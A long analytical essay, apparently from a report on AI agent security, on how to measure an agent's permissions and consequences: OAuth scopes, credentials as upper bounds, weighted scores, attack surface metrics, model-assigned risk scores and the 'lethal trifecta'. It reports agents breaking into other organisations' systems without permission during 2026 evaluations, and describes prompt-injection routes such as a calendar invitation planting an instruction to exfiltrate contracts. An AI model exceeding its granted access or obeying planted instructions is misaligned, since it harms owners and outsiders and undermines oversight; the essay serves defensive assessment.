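Most scopes name a type of operation and sometimes a resource. The limits that people care about are often more specific.

| What the owner wants | What the scope allows | What could enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail only to find flight bookings | Reading all mail | A program that passes on only booking emails |
| Pay the plumber no more than $100 | Making payments | A capped payment token |
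| Send each client one reminder a week | Sending mail | A counter in the mail tool |
| Never promise a refund | Sending mail | A person who reads each message first |

A program can easily check some of these limits, for example by comparing a payment with a cap or counting the messages sent this week. An extension of OAuth also lets a request include details such as an amount and a recipient, but Li, Tian and Jin note that service providers find it hard to adopt such changes without disrupting existing apps.

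Purpose and meaning are much harder to check. A mail system can confirm that an agent is allowed to write to a client, but sending "we will look into it" and sending "we will refund you in full" are the same operation. A second language model could check the message, though it might also misinterpret it or follow a planted instruction.

Limits on a tool's arguments, such as the recipient, don't cover every case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds limits on how much data a tool returns and on what an agent can pass to helper agents. For example, a helper agent asked to format a table shouldn't receive access to the whole database. The paper also describes systems that work out the permissions for a task from the user's written request. But a request such as "sort out the Henderson account" could mean correcting an address or closing the account, and an attacker who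 can alter the request may obtain broader permissions.

Scopes also rarely prohibit combinations. An owner may be happy for an agent to read private files or post on a public website, but not to do both in one session. With ordinary scopes, she can only grant or refuse each permission separately. Revoking access to the files before the agent posts wouldn't solve this, because the agent could still remember what it had read. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* therefore proposes keeping a record of the kinds of access an agent has had until someone discards its memory of the session.

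### Whether a grant is an upper bound

An assessor would like to treat an agent's credentials as the limit of what it can do. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gives the best argument for this. An agent can't misuse a credential it was never issued, however capable or deceptive it is. A rule in the agent's instructions is weaker because the agent can disobey it.

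The argument holds for the missing credential, but an agent may have other ways to reach the same system. The company in Zhou and colleagues' study had given outsiders no credentials for its customer database, but anyone could still read it. An agent with internet access can use any publicly accessible system, and a list of its credentials won't include those systems.

People can also widen an agent's reach without meaning to. An agent that can only send mail could ask an administrator to delete a database, and the administrator might agree if the message seemed routine. Some permissions let their holder obtain others, as with cloud roles, so an agent may gain more access than it was first given.

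Agents don't always stay within the access people have given them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without those organisations' permission during cybersecurity evaluations. A record of what the agents were allowed to do would have been a poor guide to what they could reach. These were tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do the same.

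A grant is an upper bound on what an agent can reach only if the list of credentials includes every one the agent can find, every system within reach enforces its limits, and nobody with greater access is willing to act on the agent's requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* similarly excludes credentials and connections that the owner hasn't declared from its guarantees.

Narrow credentials are still useful when these conditions aren't fully met. A read-only token prevents accidental deletion through that token, even if a determined attacker could find another route. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who wrote to the US government about agent security widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

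An assessor can test some of the conditions. She can set up a copy of the system with no real data, have the agent attempt an action that its credential should forbid, and check that the system refuses. She can also search the agent's computer for forgotten keys and block network connections that the agent doesn't need. If she can't check these things, she should record the grant as what the agent is authorised to do and note that it may be able to reach more.

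## Combining privileges and consequences into one measure

Working out what an agent can do produces a list of permissions. To tell whether one agent reaches further than another, or whether an agent's reach has grown since last year, an assessor has to compare lists. She can do this by scoring them, but first she has to decide what to count, how to remove duplicates, how to grade each entry and how to combine the grades. Any of these decisions can change which list scores higher.

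### What to count

The unit could be a tool, a server or a whole agent. Tools are the smallest of the three, but developers decide how to divide functions among them, often for reasons that have little to do with reach. For example, a developer might split a database tool that runs any command into one tool for queries and another for changes, so that the agent software can ask for confirmation only before a change. If a query weighs 1 and a change weighs 10, the sum over tools rises from 10 to 11, even though the agent can do exactly what it could before. A vendor who wanted a low score could pack ten dangerous functions into one "manage account" tool.

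Counting servers has a similar problem, because a server with 90 tools and a server with one would each be a single entry.

It is better to list distinct effects on distinct resources, such as "delete records in the customer database", and to score the agent as a whole. The list then stays the same however developers package the functions. The assessor must still decide whether thirty code repositories are one resource or thirty, but either choice works if she applies the same rule to every agent.

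A survey of public tools doesn't show which tools end up in the same agent, so it can't use this unit. Stein therefore grades the type of action for each tool, since one server can offer both reading and writing, and the environment for each server, since a server's tools usually share one.

Duplicates can considerably inflate a survey's count. Stein took 841 servers from one well-known list and 781 from another. Together the lists contained 1,366 different servers, all of which had already turned up on GitHub or Smithery, so including both lists would have added 1,622 entries to the total but no new servers.

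Within one agent, duplicates are usually different routes to the same effect. If an agent can send mail from its owner's account through both a mail tool and a logged-in browser, "send mail" should count once. The record should still name both routes, because an agent whose mail tool is blocked could still send mail through the browser.

### Why ranks cannot simply be added

Most of the scales for grading permissions only rank levels, so they show that one level is worse than another but not how much worse. Examples are Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility levels, which run from R0 to R4, and Stein's payment levels, which run from 0 to 4.

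Suppose a company grades reversibility from 1, for effects that anyone can undo, to 4, for effects that no one can. One agent has two permissions at level 3, and another has one at level 4 and one at level 1. Adding the levels gives 6 for the first agent and 5 for the second. If the company had instead numbered the levels 1, 2, 5 and 50, which keeps them in the same order, the totals would be 10 and 51. The first agent scored higher only because the levels were evenly spaced, and the company had no evidence for that spacing.

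Adding the privilege and consequence ranks also treats one step of privilege as equal to one step of consequence, though nobody has judged them equal. If each rank runs from 1 to 3, administering the staff lunch rota (privilege 3, consequence 1) and reading a patient's full file (privilege 1, consequence 3) both score 4. Multiplying the ranks also produces a tie, with both scoring 3.

If an assessor plans to add weights together, the ratios between them have to be meaningful. A weight of 100 for an irreversible action and 1 for a read should mean that she considers one bad irreversible action as serious as a hundred bad reads. She can sometimes base the ratio on money. If a wrong lookup costs a company $20 in staff time and a spending cap limits a false payment to $900, the payment should weigh 45 times as much as the lookup. Other harms, such as showing a receptionist someone's diagnosis,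 have no such price.

#### Tools that fit no single grade

A browser or a tool that runs any command could belong almost anywhere on these scales. Stein contrasts a cryptocurrency transfer tool, whose risks are clear, with a browser tool, which can download either malware or a file the user needs. A grade that averaged these two outcomes would not describe either one accurately.

An assessor can instead give such a tool a range, from what it can do without logging in anywhere to everything its saved logins allow. She can narrow the range by removing logins or limiting the tool to a few approved sites. If the range stays wide, she should report the full range.

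#### Labels written to lower the score

A score based on tool annotations gives developers a reason to mark their tools read-only. Treating unlabelled tools as destructive encourages developers to add labels, but not to make them accurate. Having a language model grade the tool descriptions doesn't remove the incentive, since developers write those too. A dishonest developer could also include text meant to influence the grading model.

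False labels are much less of a problem when the grade depends on the agent's credentials. A target system that refuses to delete anything with a read-only token will still refuse if the label is false. The Model Context Protocol blog makes the related suggestion that software enforcing a company's rules can use annotations if it checks them against other signals. A public survey has no credentials to check, so researchers could install a random sample of servers in an isolated environment and test whether the labels are true.

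### Forty lookups against three irreversible actions

We can test the measure on the two agents from the beginning. One has forty read-only lookups, none of them sensitive. The other has three integrations that let it send mail, transfer money and delete a live database. Each of these three counts as one irreversible action, assuming nobody can restore the database. A read weighs 1, and an irreversible action weighs either 10 or 100.

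| Rule | Forty lookups | Three irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, irreversible action weighs 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Sum, irreversible action weighs 100 | 40 | 300 |
| Maximum | 1 | 10 or 100 |
| Number of irreversible actions | 0 | 3 |
| Profile | 40 reads, 0 irreversible | 0 reads, 3 irreversible |

The agents' sums are equal when an irreversible action is weighted 40/3 (about 13.3) times as heavily as a read. Two people who put the ratio at 12 and 15 nearly agree, but they would rank the agents in opposite orders.

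A sum also lets many low-consequence integrations outweigh one high-consequence integration. With a weight of 100, an agent with 301 weather lookups would still outrank the agent that can empty the bank account.

The maximum has the advantage of needing only ranks, because renumbering the levels in the same order never changes which is highest. It scores the second agent highest as long as an irreversible action ranks above a read. But it gives an agent with one irreversible action the same score as an agent with fifty.

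Counting the entries above a threshold avoids this but ignores everything below the threshold. An agent that can reversibly edit every record a company owns would score 0. Vendors may also game the threshold. If payments of $100 or more count as serious, they may start offering tools with a $99 limit.

*A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021), a review of ways to measure software's exposure to attack, mentions another rule, the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. Applied to these integrations with a weight of 10, it gives √40, or 6.3, for the lookups and √300, or 17.3, for the other agent. The plain sum with the same weights gave the opposite order. Both rules belong to the family

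(Σ *wᵢᵖ*)^(1/*p*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight of each entry. Setting *p* to 1 gives the sum, setting it to 2 gives the Euclidean norm, and the result approaches the maximum as *p* grows. In this example the order changes when *p* is about 1.12. The choice of rule therefore expresses a view about how far many small permissions can add up to a large one, and an assessor has to defend it as she would the weights.

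The profile doesn't require such a choice, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Here the first agent has more reads and the second has more irreversible actions, so the profile doesn't rank them.

### Comparisons that hold for any reasonable weights

Some comparisons between weighted sums come out the same for all weights that put the levels in the right order, even if the exact weights are arbitrary.

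Suppose there are three levels, with weight *r* for a read, *v* for a reversible change and *i* for an irreversible action, where 0 < *r* ≤ *v* ≤ *i*. Let *N*₁ be the number of entries at any level, *N*₂ the number that are changes of either kind, and *N*₃ the number that are irreversible. The weighted sum is then

*r* × *N*₁ + (*v* − *r*) × *N*₂ + (*i* − *v*) × *N*₃.

None of the three multipliers can be negative, so an agent whose *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ are all at least as high as another's can't have a lower score, whatever the weights.

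| Agent | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | *N*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 reads | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 3 irreversible actions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: A with a payment tool added | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| D: 30 reads, 8 reversible changes, 4 irreversible actions | 42 | 12 | 4 |

C scores higher than A for any weights, and D scores higher than all the others. A and B remain unranked because A has the higher *N*₁ and B the higher *N*₃. This method is especially useful for tracking one agent over time, because adding a permission always raises the score and replacing a read with a write never lowers it. It works only if everyone accepts the levels. Someone who thinks reading patient files is worse than editing a lunch rota needs a separate level for sensitive reads.

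Partial agreement about the weights can settle further cases. A committee may never agree on an exact weight for irreversible actions, but if every member gives an irreversible action more than 20 times the weight of a read, they all rank B above A.

A range for a browser works in the same way. Suppose agent A gains a browser that might be able to send mail and make payments through saved logins, and each irreversible action weighs 100. A's score is then between 41 and 241, which is below B's 300 either way. If the browser might also be able to delete the database, the top of the range is 341 and A might score above B, so the database login is the one the assessor needs to check.

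Researchers who study attacks on equipment keep dimensions separate for similar reasons. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) plots the damage an attack would do against its cost to the attacker. In its factory example, one attack does 200 units of damage at a cost of 1, while another does 10 at a cost of 2. The first does more damage at a lower cost, so an attacker would prefer it without having to weight the two measures. The attacks that no other attack beats on both measures form the Pareto front, and an owner can examine these attacks without deciding how much damage is worth one unit of cost.

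### The attack surface metric

Scoring by privilege has a precedent in software security. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting the opportunities a program gives an attacker instead of the bugs in its code. *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) then weighted each opportunity, because in a plain count they would all matter equally.

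They consider three kinds of resource: the program's functions that exchange data with the outside, the channels through which others connect to it, and the stored data it shares with them. Each resource contributes

damage potential / effort.

A function's damage potential is a number based on the privilege it runs with, and effort is a number based on the access an attacker must first obtain. The metric then adds up the contributions within each kind.

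Manadhata and colleagues tested this on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. The table shows the calculation for Courier's functions. "Root" is the account that can do anything on a computer.

| The function runs as | The caller must be | Functions | Damage / effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Anyone | 56 | 5/1 | 280 |
| Root | A logged-in user | 31 | 5/3 | 51.7 |
| An ordinary user | A logged-in user | 142 | 3/3 | 142 |

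Courier's contributions add up to about 474. Manadhata and colleagues print a total of 522, which doesn't follow from their own figures, but either total is higher than Cyrus's score of about 384. Courier also scores higher for shared data (72 to 67) but lower for channels (2.25 to 3.25). The metric keeps these three results separate. Cyrus is the better choice for someone worried about an intruder taking over the computer, and Courier for someone worried about open connections.

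Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers 5 and 3 are subjective, so they tested how much the choice matters. They recalculated the scores with gaps of 1 to 20 between neighbouring grades. Courier scored higher than Cyrus for almost every combination of gaps, because it has far more functions that outsiders can reach. ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two file-transfer programs, have nearly the same number of functions, and their order depended on the gaps. Wu-FTPD scored higher, by 445 to 350, when root had a weight of 7 and an ordinary user 3. With root at 37 and a different gap for access, ProFTPD scored higher, by 1,785 to 1,672.

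An assessor of agents could run the same test and report which rankings change. Readers could then see whether a conclusion depends on the weights, though this wouldn't make the weights correct.

The metric supports comparisons between similar programs, or two versions of one program, based on what an attacker could do and how easily. It doesn't measure how many flaws the code contains. Its damage figures cover only technical harm, such as gaining root access, although Manadhata and colleagues say the framework could include financial loss. An assessor who adopted it unchanged would measure privilege but not consequence. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) later built on the metric for systems that combine software with physical equipment.

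Dividing by effort makes sense for attacks but not for an agent's own mistakes. A payment tool behind a strong login is hard for a stranger to reach, so its ratio of damage to effort is low. But the agent already has the login and can pay the wrong person without any attacker. An assessor could keep two figures, one for damage alone and one for damage divided by the effort a stranger needs to get text to the agent. The payment tool's damage figure would be the same in every agent, but its second figure would be higher in an agent that reads mail from the public than in one that receives messages only from staff.

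Simpler scores leave out even more. *ICAR, a categorical framework to connect vulnerability, threat and asset managements* (2023) describes adding up the standard severity scores of a system's known flaws, which assumes that every affected machine matters equally. The paper calls this total simplistic and quotes the US vulnerability database's warning that these severity scores do not measure risk.

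### A scale for agents' efficacy

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents directly by "efficacy", an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment. The grade depends on how much the agent can change and on the kind of environment it works in. Stein mentions their work as an example for classifying action tools more finely.

| What the agent can do | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
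|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Have a minor impact | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Have an intermediate impact | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Have a comprehensive impact | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An agent in a mediated environment affects the world only through people who act on its output, while an agent in a physical environment handles objects directly.

The table supports the idea that a weak permission in a consequential setting can deserve as much attention as a strong one elsewhere, but it doesn't justify the exact grades. Below the first row, each step down or to the right adds one to the grade, so the table is a sum of ranks. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same grade, E.3, as one that can slightly change something physical, such as the brightness of a lamp. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades as rough guidance before deployment, and say that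 the balance between environments may need adjusting and that the grades could also account for speed, scale or reversibility.

Some common integrations fit the table badly. An agent that displays patient records only observes, so it gets E.0, the same as a weather lookup. A bank transfer has no obvious column because the agent neither needs a person to act on its output nor handles a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a system that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. An assessor could relabel the last column "acts without a person in between", which would put the system that executes trades there.

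They also suggest measuring impact by empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence what it will perceive later. Empowerment is scaled from 0 to 1, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67. This is more objective than a verbal grade, but it can miss consequences for other people. If an agent pays a false invoice and sees only the word "done", the payment hardly affects what the agent perceives next, even though the account's owner has lost money.

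### Risk scores given by Claude

In the study that estimated how often agents take irreversible actions, Anthropic also had Claude score each call's risk from 1 to 10, rather than using fixed criteria. A score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Claude scored autonomy separately. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

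| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Displaying medical records scored higher than trading cryptocurrency, although displaying them only reads data and a trade is usually irreversible. Weights of 1 for a read and 100 for an irreversible action would reverse the order. Claude's order is defensible because the records are sensitive and many of the trades may have been small or simulated.

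The ratio between two scores depends on where the scale starts, so a score of 4.4 for displaying records doesn't make it twice as risky as an action that scores 2.2. The scale starts at 1. If it started at 0, the same scores would be 3.4 and 1.2, a ratio of nearly three to one. Anthropic says the scores are more meaningful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

The averages can also conceal dangerous calls. A cluster could average 2.2 because every call scored close to 2, or because 87% of calls scored 1 and 13% scored 10. A security team would treat those two clusters differently. Clusters with too few calls or customers don't appear in the results, so a rare but dangerous use could be missing.

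These scores measure Claude's impression of how bad it would be if a particular call went wrong, given the surrounding instructions and conversation. They don't measure the agent's permissions, so a $5 trade from a wallet containing a million dollars could reasonably score low. Claude also can't see protections outside that context, such as a bank's spending limit or a person who reviews the agent's output later.

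Because Claude uses its general judgement, it can consider dangers that a list of criteria might omit. However, nobody can trace how a cluster received a score of 4.4, and a newer model might score the same calls differently. Anthropic says it validated its classifications against internal data where possible.

The simplest further test is to score the same calls again with the same model, and then with another company's model, to see how stable the results are. Agreement between models wouldn't be enough to show that the scores are correct, because models can share the same mistake.

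Another test would change one fact at a time. The score for a database command should rise if the agent's credential lets it delete data instead of only reading it, and the score for a trade should fall if the account is simulated. This would show whether Claude responds to the right details or mainly to alarming words such as "medical".

Specialists could also compare calls in pairs. It is hard to say whether displaying a record deserves a 4 or a 5, but a hospital's privacy officer can probably say which of two disclosures is worse. Comparing a disclosure with a trade would still require someone to weigh privacy against money.

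Actual harm would be the best evidence, but measuring it would take a lot of data. If serious harm followed one in 100,000 high-scoring calls and one in a million low-scoring calls, a million calls of each kind would produce about ten incidents in the first group and one in the second. Someone would also have to trace each incident back to the call that caused it.

### Integrations that are more dangerous together

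Adding up weights assumes that an integration contributes the same amount whatever else the agent has. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the best-known exception. The private data an agent can read is open to theft if the agent also encounters content that strangers may have written and can send information out.

For instance, an attacker might plant an instruction in a calendar invitation telling the agent to find the user's contracts and post them to a web address. The theft would fail if the agent lacked any one of the three capabilities, because it could not read the contracts, would not see the planted instruction, or could not send anything.

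A score can represent this with an extra term. Let *p*, *u* and *s* each be 1 if the agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and 0 otherwise. Then

score = *a* × *p* + *b* × *u* + *c* × *s* + *k* × *p* × *u* × *s*.

If *a* and *c* are 5, *b* is 1 and *k* is 100, an agent with any two of the capabilities scores at most 10, while an agent with all three scores 111. Removing any one of the three lowers the score by more than 100, so the owner can give up whichever she needs least.

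A mail account alone gives an agent access to private messages, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send messages out. An assessor who gives "mail" a single moderate weight would miss this combination.

A 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog draws on Willison's argument and says that risk depends on the whole session, because users often combine tools from several servers. A tool that searches mail, for example, can't be classed as safe or dangerous on its own. The post quotes a reader's proposal to label tools by which of the three capabilities they have, so that the agent software could prevent all three from being combined. The labels would let the software require approval for sending anything once the agent had read a stranger's text, though they wouldn't help the model recognise a planted instruction.

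Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that the trifecta restricts what people can use agents for more than they realise. His examples include agents that can see invoices or personnel files and also read suppliers' documents. If many useful agents have all three capabilities, a yes-or-no flag for the trifecta can't rank them. An assessor would also need to grade how sensitive the data is, who can write to the agent, and whether it can send to any address or only to approved ones.

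The three capabilities are also specific to data theft. A planted instruction to pay someone can succeed even if the agent has no access to private data. The measure therefore needs a term combining untrusted content with each consequential action, in addition to the term for theft. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* similarly assigns damage to combinations of steps as well as to single steps, because several small failures may together disable part of a plant.

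Some integrations make others safer. A tool that restores backups has powerful write access, so adding up the risk of each integration would count it as extra danger, even though it could make an irreversible deletion reversible. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes the same flaw in attack surface measures, where a system's score improves when someone uninstalls security software. A combined measure should subtract risk when an agent has both a deletion tool and a restore tool, unless the agent can also delete the backups.

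No one could set every such term by hand, because forty integrations form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. An assessor would instead check for a short list of known combinations and might miss a new one.

### Availability, grants and use

An assessor also has to decide whether to weigh the tools that exist, the permissions people grant, or the actions agents take. Stein found that action tools made up 65% of monthly downloads by February 2026, while Anthropic found that only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. Both figures can be right because Stein measured tools offered rather than calls made, and most actions, such as editing a file, are reversible. The two studies also covered different groups of users.

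Suppose 100 agents each have 20 tools. Thirteen of each agent's tools can take actions, and two of those thirteen can take irreversible ones. On a normal day, each agent makes 250 calls, two of them irreversible.

| What the assessor counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tools that can act | 13 / 20 | 65% |
| Share of calls that are irreversible | 2 / 250 | 0.8% |
| Share of agents able to do something irreversible | 100 / 100 | 100% |

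If the owners of 70 agents issue read-only credentials, the first figure stays at 65%, because the tools haven't changed. The third falls to 30%. The second would also fall, to about 0.24% if the agents still made the same number of calls, because only 30 agents could complete an irreversible call.

Each basis suits a different purpose. Availability gives early warning, since developers publish tools before most people use them. Grants are what a company needs when it approves an agent, because they determine the damage the agent could do through its authorised access. Use is needed for estimating how often harm will occur. If *n* is the number of calls of one kind, *q* the chance that such a call goes wrong and *L* the average loss when it does, the expected loss is

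Σ *n* × *q* × *L*.

An agent that makes 10,000 lookups, each with a 1% chance of a $20 mistake, has an expected loss of $2,000. Two deletions, each with a 0.1% chance of a $500,000 mistake, add $1,000. By this measure the lookups are the bigger problem, although only a mistaken deletion could ruin a small company. Such a company should consider the largest possible loss as well as the expected loss.

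Patterns of use also change. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. *A Survey on Security Metrics* discusses a proposal to count only the parts of a system's attack surface that have already been attacked, and warns that attackers may use the other parts later. A measure of an agent's reach should therefore give full weight to its permission to delete backups even if it has never deleted one and the permission adds nothing to an estimate of last year's losses.
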